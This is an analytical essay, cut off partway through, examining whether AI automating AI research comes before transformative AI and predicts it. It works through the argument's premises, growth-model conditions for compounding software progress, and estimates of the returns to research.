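# The argument that AI speeding up AI research comes before transformative AI and predicts it

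## What the argument says and what it assumes

AI developers now use their own models to help build the next ones. The *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes how this could become a feedback loop, in which better models take on a larger part of the research and the research yields better models. Some researchers and forecasters expect this loop to speed up AI research inside the developers before AI has broad effects on the economy, and they treat the speed-up as a sign that much larger changes will follow. These are separate claims. A speed-up could come first and lead to little, or it could be a good sign of larger changes in principle but arrive after they had begun.

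### The main terms

Transformative AI is, roughly, AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky (2016) gave this definition in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Because it left so much to judgement, he added a more detailed one. AI meets the detailed definition if it can do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition. AI also qualifies if it can do the work behind most of the full-time jobs of 2016 at about the cost of employing people, or if some technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself drive the transition.

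The tests about scientists and jobs concern what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it that way. AI able to replace most scientists might exist for years before factories or hospitals changed. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every fact but disagree about whether the research speed-up came first, because one defines transformative AI by its abilities and the other by the upheaval it causes. The claim that the speed-up comes first only makes sense if transformative AI means the upheaval.

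Even then, the meaning of "transformative AI" is unclear. Open Philanthropy later wrote that most people who encountered its definition misunderstood it, perhaps because talk of a "4th industrial revolution" sounds so similar. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) raises the harder problem that nobody has spelled out what it would mean for AI to cause change on the scale of the industrial revolution. There is therefore no agreed way to measure the outcome that a research speed-up is supposed to predict.

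The inputs to AI progress are easier to identify. Developers train a model by using large amounts of computing power (training compute) to process large amounts of data. Before that, their staff look for better methods, which takes people's time (research labour) and more computing power for test runs (experiment compute). *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the labour roughly between two jobs. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas deserve computing power. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs and build datasets. Once models do some of this work, the computing power used to run them is also an input.

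AI research produces software progress, which is improvement in AI from better algorithms, data and training methods, with the amount of hardware held fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures the algorithmic part by the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. On one simple version of this measure, efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, because the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, at predicting text fell by that factor. Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by software efficiency, so a developer with three times the chips and software three times as efficient has nine times the effective compute.

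Research uplift and the progress multiplier are easy to confuse. Research uplift is how many times more research work staff get done in a given time with AI than without it. The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they would without AI's help in research. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) gives a current example of the difference. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation nonprofit METR, estimates that AI makes research at the developer Anthropic about ten times faster, while METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at only about twice the earlier pace.

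Suppose, for illustration, that a project takes ten weeks, half spent on staff work and half waiting for experiments to run. A tenfold research uplift cuts the staff work to half a week, but the project still takes five and a half weeks, so software improves only about 1.8 times as fast. Suppose also that half of the growth in effective compute came from buying more chips, and that this growth continues at the same rate. Effective compute then grows only about 1.4 times as fast. Linch notes that physicists at Los Alamos who thought twice as fast would not have halved the time to an atomic bomb. A developer whose engineers all report tenfold productivity may therefore be improving its models only modestly faster than it otherwise would.

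### From Good's machine to a claim about software

The idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

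Later writers have mostly kept Good's reasoning but dropped his "unquestionably". Yudkowsky, who popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement", treats Good's conclusion as an open question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and asks how large the return is when intelligence is used to make more intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues, with support from the evaluation nonprofit METR, answer that the return may be too low for an explosion, even if a machine can do all of AI research. Ideas may become harder to find faster than machines get better at finding them, or some other input may run short.

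Good's version has another limitation, which matters more for forecasting. It begins with a machine that already beats people at everything, so the transformative technology exists by the time the loop starts, and the loop can't give early warning of it. The modern version begins with models that help with part of the research, and the loop gets stronger as that part grows, so a speed-up could be an early sign of transformative AI. But the modern version also has to assume that AI will be able to do AI research before it can do most other work. Good's version doesn't need this assumption because his machine can do everything.

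*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the current statement of the argument. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, are co-authors, as are Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose companies are trying to automate their own research. The paper concentrates on software because a developer can use a better model in research almost at once, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. In the paper's account, AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which builds better systems, which enlarge the workforce again. The paper calls this an intelligence explosion if it compresses years of progress into months or less. Such an explosion requires software-only acceleration, which is progress that keeps speeding up through better software alone, with no growth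 in hardware or human staff. Software-only acceleration is a less dramatic idea, because it could also be slow or short.

The term "recursive self-improvement", common in headlines, is best avoided. METR (2026) found that some people use it for any feedback in which models help build better models, others only for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, and others only for research that runs without people. The claim that recursive self-improvement "has begun" can therefore be trivially true or astonishing, depending on which meaning the speaker intends.

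### Seven premises

In its full form the argument needs all of the following.

1. AI can take over much of AI research before it can take over most other work.
2. Developers adopt their own new models quickly.
3. More research work yields faster software progress.
4. Returns to research are high enough for the gain to compound, so that each improvement speeds up the next.
5. Better software can carry the acceleration for a while without more hardware.
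6. The wider economy adopts AI more slowly than the developers do.
7. Much faster AI progress leads to transformative AI.

The claim that the speed-up comes first depends mainly on early automation (1), quick adoption inside developers (2) and slow adoption elsewhere (6). The claim that it predicts what follows depends mainly on a chain from research work to faster progress (3), compounding (4), acceleration through software alone (5) and finally transformative AI (7). Assumption 3 also affects the first claim, because if more research work failed to speed up software, AI could still provide an early research uplift, but AI progress itself would not accelerate early.

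Experts disagree about where this chain is weak. Toner and colleagues describe four pictures of automation that led workshop participants to misunderstand one another. In the "explosion" picture, every link holds and each bottleneck is soon overcome. In the "fizzle" picture, AI does more and more of the research, but the results are too small to drive further gains, so progress doesn't compound. The third picture is named after Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that when some parts of a process speed up, the remaining parts limit the overall speed. In this picture, AI writes the code and runs the experiments, but people still have to devise the research programmes, and overall progress stays manageable. In the "expanding pie" picture, people keep finding new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do, so progress may be very fast even though automation is never complete. The argument therefore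 does not strictly need AI to do all of the research.

After the same workshop, Toner and colleagues doubted that evidence could settle the matter in advance, since each camp can explain away what it sees. When models struggle with a mouse and keyboard, a sceptic concludes that they lack general intelligence, while an optimist blames the software around the model and expects the problem to disappear once that software is fixed. When AI automates another set of tasks, the optimist expects progress to continue, while the sceptic thinks the easy tasks are running out. This is a good reason to say beforehand what would count as a failure of each premise.

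### What "coming first" depends on

Chan and colleagues give four reasons to expect early automation of AI research. The work is mostly digital, so it requires little physical action. It has many clear measures of success, such as whether a change makes a model cheaper to train. Automating it would give a company a large advantage over its rivals. AI companies also have unmatched data on their own workflows and the expertise to use it. Toner and colleagues add that people who build a model know which jobs to give it and which not to. One developer's employee said at the workshop that he had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made alone.

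The weak point is the word "measures", because it is much easier to tell whether code runs than whether a research question is worth a year of work. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that recent gains come largely from training on tasks whose answers a program can check, and that they may not carry over to research judgement. He cites an experiment in which agents (AI systems that work through a task on their own) attempted research questions from unpublished human papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents could build the experimental setup but kept pursuing approaches that had clearly failed. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) report a similar shortfall. They asked models to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent human paper that the models had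 never seen, and the best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain.

These results show that AI research is not yet automated, but they do not test premise 1, which is about whether AI research will be automated before other work. Models that lack the judgement to run a research programme may also lack the judgement to run a hospital or a shipping firm. Evidence against the premise would be whole industries running largely on AI while AI developers still had to wait for people to choose the experiments. The premise would also be weaker if the expanding pie persisted and the new human tasks limited the speed of research.

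Fast adoption (2) looks like a safer assumption, since researchers at AI companies often use new models before the public can, and a company that held back would expect its rivals to go ahead. However, Cunningham and colleagues, who define research as automatable when AI can match human researchers at equal cost, note that companies might still employ people because of regulation or slow diffusion. Governments could also delay adoption on purpose, for example by requiring outside evaluation of AI systems before developers use them internally, which Chan and colleagues suggest they consider. Evidence against the assumption would be a long gap between a company having a capable model and that model changing how its research gets done, or outside customers benefiting from the model as much and as soon as the company does.

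The argument also relies on slow adoption elsewhere (6), since most sectors lack the developers' advantages. Toner and colleagues suggest that a model may need large amounts of data from a line of work before it does that work well, and developers can collect such data much more easily about AI research than about anything else. If so, large effects in other sectors will come some time after AI research is highly automated.

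Better models earn developers more revenue, which they spend on chips and data to make still better models. Cunningham and colleagues regard this loop as self-evidently at work already within single firms. Some economic effects, such as developers' sales and the building of data centres, therefore arrive with the research speed-up or before it, so premise 6 is plausible only if "broad effects" excludes them. A version of the loop could in principle run through the whole economy, with AI raising national output and the extra output paying for more computing power. Growth would then come first and cause much of the acceleration in AI. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower. If productivity rose sharply across many industries while AI research was still moving at its old pace, both this expectation and the claim about order would be wrong.

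### What "predicting" depends on

Chan and colleagues defend (3), the claim that more research work yields faster software progress, by arguing that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or slower. This is suggestive, but it doesn't show that ten times more researchers would speed progress up as much, because they would have to queue for computers that a much smaller staff would leave idle.

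The possible gain in labour is large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power for running models to generate about 10^13 tokens (fragments of text) a day. In one set of research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on a job of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, which Chan and colleagues say could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need about as much computing power to run as today's systems, and it leaves no computing power for customers. Even a hundredth of that number would far exceed the thousands of people the leading companies employ. It is less clear whether so many researchers could do anything useful, since they might duplicate each other's work and some problems have to be solved in sequence. A large research uplift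 at several developers without faster software progress would be evidence of such limits.

Compounding (4) is a more demanding condition because research tends to get harder as the easy ideas run out. Better models have to add research effort faster than the remaining problems get harder. Economists summarise this balance in one number, the returns to research effort (r). When AI does all the research, the gain compounds only if r is above 1. Feedback alone is weak evidence of compounding, since better computer chips have long powered the tools for designing better chips. AI may differ in the share of the work it can do itself.

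Even real compounding can stop. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", which happen when AI speeds up only part of the work. Let A₁ and A₂ be the efficiencies of two processes that training cannot do without. If their computing costs add up, overall efficiency A follows

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

Suppose the two processes begin equally efficient, and AI can improve only A₂. A tenfold improvement in A₂ raises overall efficiency about 1.8 times, and an infinite one would only double it. For a while, progress on A₂ looks like the start of an explosion. Then the other process takes up nearly all the resources, and the rapid progress ends unless AI learns to improve that process as well. Some processes also have hard limits. For example, code that already gets 50% of the possible performance out of a chip can improve only twofold. The key indicator is therefore whether successive generations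 of models add as much to the pace of research as earlier ones did. If each adds less, the loop is fading. Chan and colleagues think that productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level that compounding requires, though they believe newer systems are getting close.

Acceleration through software alone (5) could fail even with good returns, because ideas need testing. Test runs take computing power, training data may run short, and a full training run can last three months or more however clever the researchers are. Software and computing power have also grown together for years, so some of what looks like software progress may have been possible only because computing power was growing. The premise would look weak if software progress slowed whenever growth in computing power slowed, or if new methods kept working only at larger and larger scales. The premise is also only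 that acceleration lasts "for a while", and six months of acceleration would lead to a very different forecast from five years of it.

The argument then moves from faster AI progress to transformative AI (7). In the economists' version, from *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, abundant machine intelligence may greatly boost both technology outside AI and the production of goods and services if people deploy it throughout the economy. Some participants in the Georgetown workshop found it self-evident that AI good enough to do AI research would be good at most other things. Others expected it to need costly new data for each field. Toner and colleagues trace the disagreement to uncertainty about how little data future models will need to learn an unfamiliar task and how far simulation can replace slow trial and error in the real world.

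Cunningham and colleagues include the same doubt in their model by dividing AI's capabilities into narrow and broad. Narrow capabilities feed back into AI research by helping to improve algorithms. Broad capabilities produce economic value but don't feed back, so the loop can speed up without broad capabilities improving any faster. They think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term, mainly in software, mathematics and other work that is easy to check, but that this could spill over into broad capabilities. For instance, an advanced narrow system might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples. Chan and colleagues concede that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. It would be strong evidence against premise 7 if AI research went much faster for a year or two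 but models improved no faster than before at work with vague goals and slow feedback.

The reasons for expecting AI research to speed up first also make the speed-up weaker evidence that transformative AI will follow. AI research is a good candidate for early automation because it is digital, quick to test and familiar to the people who build the models, while most of the economy has none of these features. The more a forecaster relies on these differences, the more confident they can be that the speed-up will come first, but the less they can infer from it about the rest of the economy. Linch notes that the models behind the speed-up at Anthropic still cannot run a medium-sized internet business, and infers that AI research seems to be closer to a well-defined field like mathematics than to entrepreneurship. If so, success in AI research is weak direct evidence of general ability, and the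 prediction has to rest on the claim that faster research will eventually produce that ability.

### A large speed-up that does not compound

Transformative AI could come much sooner even if the speedup doesn't compound. If it were ten years away at the old pace, and greater research uplift permanently doubled the pace of AI progress, it would be five years away, without an intelligence explosion. Linch similarly argues that even if the recent acceleration is a one-time jump, extrapolation puts AI that surpasses people in every cognitive field as early as 2028 or 2029.

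The argument depends heavily on the speedup lasting. If ideas keep getting harder to find, a single increase in research effort raises the pace only for a time, and holding the higher pace takes ever more effort from AI, people or machines. If the pace doubled for two years and then fell back, developers would do four years of work in two, and transformative AI would arrive after eight years instead of ten, which matters but is a smaller change than an explosion.

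The argument also assumes that more research work speeds up software progress, and that faster progress has effects outside the laboratory. If progress stalls short of transformative AI because researchers lack data from the physical world, doubling the pace only makes it stall sooner.

A one-off speed-up is also a different kind of evidence from one that compounds. If gains compound, acceleration today suggests greater acceleration later, so it is evidence about the whole course of future progress. A one-off speed-up only shortens the wait for transformative AI, and the length of that wait has to be estimated some other way. Someone who expected transformative AI in ten years can move the date earlier, but someone who expected it in a century, or had no estimate, learns much less from the same speed-up.

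## When the feedback loop speeds up in growth models

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a growth model to explain why rich countries kept employing more researchers without growing any faster. In his model ideas get harder to find, so even steady growth takes an ever larger research workforce. Applied to AI, the model gives an exact condition for compounding and some idea of what its early stages would look like.

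### The basic condition

In the form that Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses for AI, Jones's equation is

A′ = δ R^λ A^(1−β).

- A is the level of AI technology, here the efficiency of AI software, and A′ is how much it improves in a given period.
- R is research effort, and δ is a constant for how productive that effort is.
- λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplication. Researchers who work at the same time partly repeat each other's work, so with λ = 0.6, twice the effort produces only about 1.5 times the improvement.
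- β, which is above 0, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software efficiency:

A′/A = δ R^λ / A^β.

If R stays the same, growth slows as software gets better. With β = 0.4, for example, each doubling of efficiency cuts the percentage growth rate by about a quarter for the same team. People can only offset this by hiring.

AI researchers are different because their number depends on the software. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec built the same idea into their own equations decades ago, with AI labour speeding up the improvement of chips. When AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed, R is proportional to A, and the growth rate becomes

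A′/A = constant × A^(λ−β).

Growth accelerates as A rises only if r = λ/β is above 1.

The ratio λ/β is also the returns to research effort, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. This follows from the growth equation if research effort grows at a steady rate. More effort raises software's growth rate at λ times the rate at which effort grows, while the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas lowers it at β times the rate at which software grows. The two effects balance when software grows λ/β times as fast as effort. With r = 1.5, each doubling of research effort, which software now supplies, therefore brings one and a half doublings of software efficiency.

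*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) explains the threshold without equations. Once the stock of past research has doubled, increasing it by another 1% takes twice as much work. If AI's output has also exactly doubled, AI can do that work in the same time as before, and the growth rate stays constant. If output has more than doubled, the next 1% takes less time.

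(The letter r is not standard. Ord uses it for the whole exponent on A, which is 1 + λ − β. His threshold is also 1, but the other values differ, and an r of 1.5 here can be an r of 1.2 in his paper.)

### A worked example

Suppose software efficiency, A, first doubles in four months. Every time A doubles, its growth rate is multiplied by 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.5 and each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last. If β is 0.8 instead, r is 0.75 and each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long. If λ and β are equal, every doubling takes four months.

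The table gives software efficiency as a multiple of its starting level.

| Months | r = 0.75 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| 12 | 6.3 | 8 | 12 |
| 18 | 13 | 23 | 79 |
| 24 | 24 | 64 | 1,800 |

The difference between fading and explosive growth is enormous after two years but less than 10% after six months. No existing measurement could detect a difference that small because, as Tadepalli notes, published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. So even when AI does all the research, a loop that will explode looks at first much like one that will fade. In this example, a forecaster who waits for clear acceleration in the data would wait for about one of the two years.

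Human population shows the same pattern over a longer period. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill point out that successive doublings from about 200 million people in the year 0 took roughly 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people could farm more land, and they thought of better ways to farm it. An observer in 1750 would have had only one complete doubling as evidence.

### What the basic model leaves out

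When r = 1.5, the doublings take 4 months, then 3.5, then 3.0, and the infinite series adds up to about 31 months, at which point software would be infinitely efficient. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes this will happen. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect r to drop below 1 as a technology approaches physical limits, so that accelerating growth is only the steep part of an S-shaped curve. The equation may still describe much of that growth, but it can't be used to predict where the growth ends.

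Ord's own objection is that the equation treats feedback as continuous, as if every small improvement went straight back into research. In practice, a developer has to find an improvement, build it into a model and put the model to work. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time. He proves that, however large the gain from each cycle, growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

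A delay in the feedback loop matters well before growth would become infinite. In the r = 1.5 case, if gains feed back only once every four months, software efficiency reaches about 260 times its starting level after two years, instead of 1,800 times. That is still far more than the 64 times produced by growth at a constant rate, and growth keeps accelerating. But there is very little to observe, because two years contain only six rounds of feedback. Ord concludes that the default expectation should be growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite in finite time. Some loops, such as rewriting the software around a model without retraining it, could be much quicker than four months, but others, including full training runs, probably can't be.

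The basic model understates the possible speed-up in one respect, because doubling A gives a developer twice as many copies of the same AI researcher but doesn't make them any better. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making models more intelligent. In other respects the model overstates the speed-up. It treats all research effort as one quantity, so it doesn't separately account for experiment compute, a possible limit that Whitfill and Wu (2025) try to estimate in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* It also assumes that AI does all of the research from the first day, which leaves out the period when a speed-up might serve as an early warning.

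### When AI does only part of the work

Suppose AI makes a share s of research work instant and leaves the rest as it was. A project that took 100 days now takes 100 × (1 − s) days. The research uplift is therefore at most

1/(1 − s).

If AI automates half of the work, research goes at most twice as fast. The limit is 5 times as fast at 80%, 10 times at 90% and 20 times at 95%. The actual speedup is lower because AI also takes time. If AI does 80% of the work five times as fast, research goes only about 2.8 times as fast.

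The formula alone is enough to make early uplift look small. Automating the first half of the work doubles the ceiling on uplift, and so does going from 90% to 95%, which might look like a minor advance on a chart of automated tasks. If AI keeps halving the share of work that only people can do, from 100% to 50%, 25% and 12.5%, each advance covers fewer tasks than the last, but the ceiling still doubles each time. A fall in the number of newly automated tasks is therefore poor evidence that the loop is weakening.

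But progress cannot compound if AI automates only a fixed share of research, even when returns to research are high. If AI makes 80% of the work instant and then automates nothing more, research effort rises fivefold and stays there. With λ = 0.6, software progress speeds up to about 2.6 times its old pace. With β = 0.4, new ideas then get harder to find until progress slows to its old pace, by which point software is about 11 times as efficient. The same values of λ and β gave 1,800-fold growth in the table, but here the burst of progress wears off because better software no longer adds to research effort.

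Compounding thus requires either complete automation or a human share that keeps shrinking. Earlier work mostly assumed complete automation and studied its consequences. Tadepalli models how fast the human share has to shrink.

### Why capability and efficiency both have to improve

In the basic model, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Under the same assumption, a developer could replace a more capable model with many copies of a less capable one.

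He therefore divides research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of computing power on the tasks it can already do. The developer has a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed number of chips to run AI researchers, and divides them among the tasks to get the most research done.

The tasks are complements, so extra work on one only partly makes up for too little on another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily work on one task can replace work on another. At σ = 0, no substitution is possible, and the most neglected task limits overall progress. At σ = 1 or above, enough progress on some tasks can make up for almost any delay on others. Tadepalli assumes a value between 0 and 1.

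Two limits follow. Let L be the number of human researchers, X the amount of AI labour measured in human equivalents, and α the share of tasks that AI can do. Research capacity can never exceed L + X, the total labour available. Nor can it exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)),

which is what the human researchers would allow if AI labour were free and unlimited. At σ = 0 this is the familiar ceiling of 1/(1 − α) times the human workforce. At σ = 0.61, the value in Tadepalli's baseline, the ceiling is much higher, about 6 times the human workforce when AI can do half of the tasks, instead of twice. The simple formula for partial automation is thus the strictest case, and a developer that can work around missing tasks may get more than it allows.

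A small example at σ = 0 shows why neither kind of progress can replace the other. A developer has 100 human researchers and chips that yield the work of 1,000 AI researchers, and AI can do half of the tasks. Research capacity is 200, because the human researchers are the limit. If efficiency improves until the same chips yield the work of a million researchers, capacity is still 200, because the extra AI labour can't do the other half of the tasks.

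Suppose instead that AI learns to do 99% of the tasks but becomes no more efficient. The people could then support a capacity of 10,000, but the developer has only 1,100 workers, counting both people and AIs, so capacity is 1,100. Automating more tasks has spread the same AI labour over more tasks. Capacity reaches 10,000 only if AI both learns to do these tasks and becomes more efficient.

For software-only acceleration, both margins have to improve fast enough to outrun the growing difficulty of ideas. Let η be the percentage by which efficiency rises when the level of technology rises by 1%, and μ the percentage by which the human-only share shrinks. Tadepalli's two conditions are

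λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β.

The first condition is the basic one with η added to convert better technology into AI labour. If η = 1, it becomes λ > β. The second is easier to meet when σ is high, because the remaining human tasks then hold research back less. In the long run, the weaker margin determines growth, so a surplus on one never makes up for a shortfall on the other.

In the model, some research work always requires humans, but the human share can shrink fast enough for growth to explode anyway. The continued need for human work is therefore not a reason for complacency, though it is often treated as one. Forecasters can also track the human share today, since its decline is visible long before it reaches zero.

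Tadepalli's conditions describe the long run, and the early stages could look different. A developer with many chips but few tasks it can hand to AI is limited by human work, as in the first example. Research capacity then rises with every new task that AI learns, and efficiency hardly matters. If capability improves quickly, uplift begins small and progress accelerates. Later, when AI can do nearly everything, chips become the limit, and further acceleration depends on how fast the compute needed to run models falls. Even an impressive early acceleration could end at that point. This is a real risk for forecasters because Tadepalli's calibration puts efficiency much closer to its threshold than capability is to its own.

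Tadepalli's distinction between capability and efficiency is somewhat artificial, because he counts an AI getting better at a task it could already do as a gain in efficiency. An AI with far better research judgement than any person would then count as a more efficient researcher, so for single tasks he still makes the assumption he set out to avoid. His growth model also leaves out the compute used for experiments.

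### Loops through chips and the economy

AI software and chips can help improve each other. Google has reportedly used an AI system called AlphaChip to help design every new generation of its AI chips since 2020, and better chips help researchers develop better software. *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models such connections. In a simple version, software and chips each get harder to improve, but progress in one also speeds up research in the other. Together, they can then grow explosively even though neither would alone. Estimates for software by itself may therefore understate the potential for explosive growth in AI as a whole.

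The second connection is the loop through the wider economy, in which higher output pays for more chips. A richer economy no longer produces a larger population, but it does produce more machines, so automation replaces an input that growth cannot multiply with one that it can. This loop may also become necessary to sustain growth in AI spending. Davidson and colleagues calculate that if the cost of building a frontier model kept rising tenfold every two years, a single model in 2028 would cost more than 1% of US national output. They doubt that spending can keep growing at this rate unless AI enlarges the economy.

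In the simplest form of their result, growth becomes explosive if

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/(αβ_A) > 1.

The four values of f are the shares of tasks that AI does in the production of goods and services (Y), in software research (S), in research on chip quality (H) and in all other research (A). The values of β again measure how quickly ideas get harder to find, and α is now labour's share of output. Because this form ignores duplicated work, 1/β is the returns to research in each field. The condition adds up the feedback loops, weighting each by how far AI has closed it.

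Davidson and colleagues set the difficulty of ideas at about 1 in software, 0.2 in chips and 3.1 in other research. Fully automating software research alone then gives a total of 1, the border between steady and explosive growth. If 5% of the work everywhere else is also automated, and labour's share of output is 60%, chip research adds 0.25, production 0.05 and other research about 0.03. This raises the total to about 1.33, so a small amount of automation outside software is enough to make growth explosive. About three-quarters of the increase comes from chips, where returns to research have been unusually high.

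The condition does not specify timing, and an economy that meets it need not look explosive. In a simplified economy where AI does 5% of production work and tasks combine as Davidson and colleagues assume, making AI ten times better raises output by only about 12%, and making it a thousand times better raises output by about 41%. Software research could go through several doublings while national statistics showed a modest boom. This fits the claim that the speed-up comes first, but it follows almost directly from assuming full automation in software and very little elsewhere.

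Davidson and colleagues find that growth may respond slowly to automation at first and then compound rapidly. If each 1% of extra input eventually comes back as x% more input, the total effect is multiplied by 1 + x + x² and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − x). When x is 0.5, halfway to an explosion, the loop only doubles the effect of the original input. The multiplier is four at 0.75 and ten at 0.9, and at 1 there is no limit. In their benchmark, the automation needed to double long-run growth is already well over half of what explosive growth requires, so anyone who waited for economic growth to double before taking the possibility seriously would be waiting until most of that automation had happened.

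However, there is good reason to distrust the low threshold. If AI automated the same share of tasks in every part of this economy, the condition would hold at about 13%. By the formula for partial automation, making 13% of the work instant speeds up the whole by at most 15%. The two results differ so much because Davidson and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution at 1, which lets explosive progress on a few tasks speed up growth in the whole economy. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption and that it makes the threshold strikingly low. They illustrate the alternative with a machine that makes infinite left shoes, which leaves the number of pairs unchanged. Their assumption may be reasonable for small changes in automation, but it is much less reasonable when the automated part of the economy has grown a thousandfold and the rest has not.

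Acceleration is more likely if the feedback loop includes chip technology and chip production as well as software, but it is then less useful as an early sign of transformative AI. In what they call a rough research note, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the chance that the software loop alone can sustain acceleration at about 50%, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation. They put it at about 75% if AI also improves chip technology, and about 90% if robots also build the chips. An acceleration that needs new factories would come later and more slowly, and would take place partly in the economy itself, so the research speed-up would be more a part of the change it was supposed to predict than a warning of it.

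### How strong the loop is with present models

The models discussed so far use levels of efficiency that nobody can observe directly. Cunningham and colleagues rewrite the condition in terms of a published score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI benchmarks. The loop sustains its own acceleration if the product of three quantities is above 1: the returns to research, the increase in research effort from a more capable model, and the increase in capability from more efficient software.

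They set the returns to research at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. From past models, they estimate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. To keep pace, a 4.5-point gain has to roughly double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point. For instance, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

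The actual figure appears to be lower. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work. By spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and staff work is only one input to research, so the gain per point may be lower still.

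But 9% is an average over a period when the effect was growing. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure would be about 19% per point, above the threshold. The threshold also depends on r, and would fall to about 10% if r were 1.5 instead of 1. The calculation is good evidence that the loop was too weak over those roughly sixteen months as a whole, but much weaker evidence about its strength at the end. In a July 2026 note for METR, two of the co-authors describe the calibration as very loose and a first draft, and say that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

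In this model too, uplift can stay small for a long time before it matters. Cunningham and colleagues remark that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did much more for research productivity than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Early models improved a great deal without helping the people who built them. The strength of the loop therefore depends on the gain from the latest step in capability, which is easy to miss in total uplift. A developer with a small uplift that nearly all arrived in the past two months would have a stronger loop than one with a large uplift built up over several years, if the latter's newest model had added little.

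### When the early gains are the largest

Not every model has a slow start. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only up to a certain height. The robot is cheap to run and has plenty of time, so it soon picks every apple within reach. The remaining apples are as hard to get as before.

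In this picture, the first months with a new model bring the biggest gains. A developer may find hundreds of small inefficiencies in its training code that no employee had had time to fix, and progress jumps until few are left to fix. Someone who expected uplift to start small and compound would mistake the jump for proof that the feedback loop was already powerful, when it came from clearing a backlog.

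The jump and the slow start can also occur together, because each new model can make discoveries that earlier models could not. If those discoveries help make the next model more capable, the gains grow with each generation and the loop compounds. More efficient code frees chips for research but does not teach a model to do new tasks, while a better training method might. If people still have to make the discoveries that extend what models can do, the gains arrive at the pace of human research, and large gains after every release would look like acceleration even though the loop was not compounding.

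## What past progress says about returns to research

Growth models show why it matters whether the returns to research effort (r) are above 1, but they don't determine its value. No developer has automated all of its research, which is when r would matter most, so researchers estimate r from years when people did nearly all the work. They compare how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew.

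### How to estimate r

If efficiency and effort both grow at steady rates, the growth equation reduces r to a ratio:

r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research effort.

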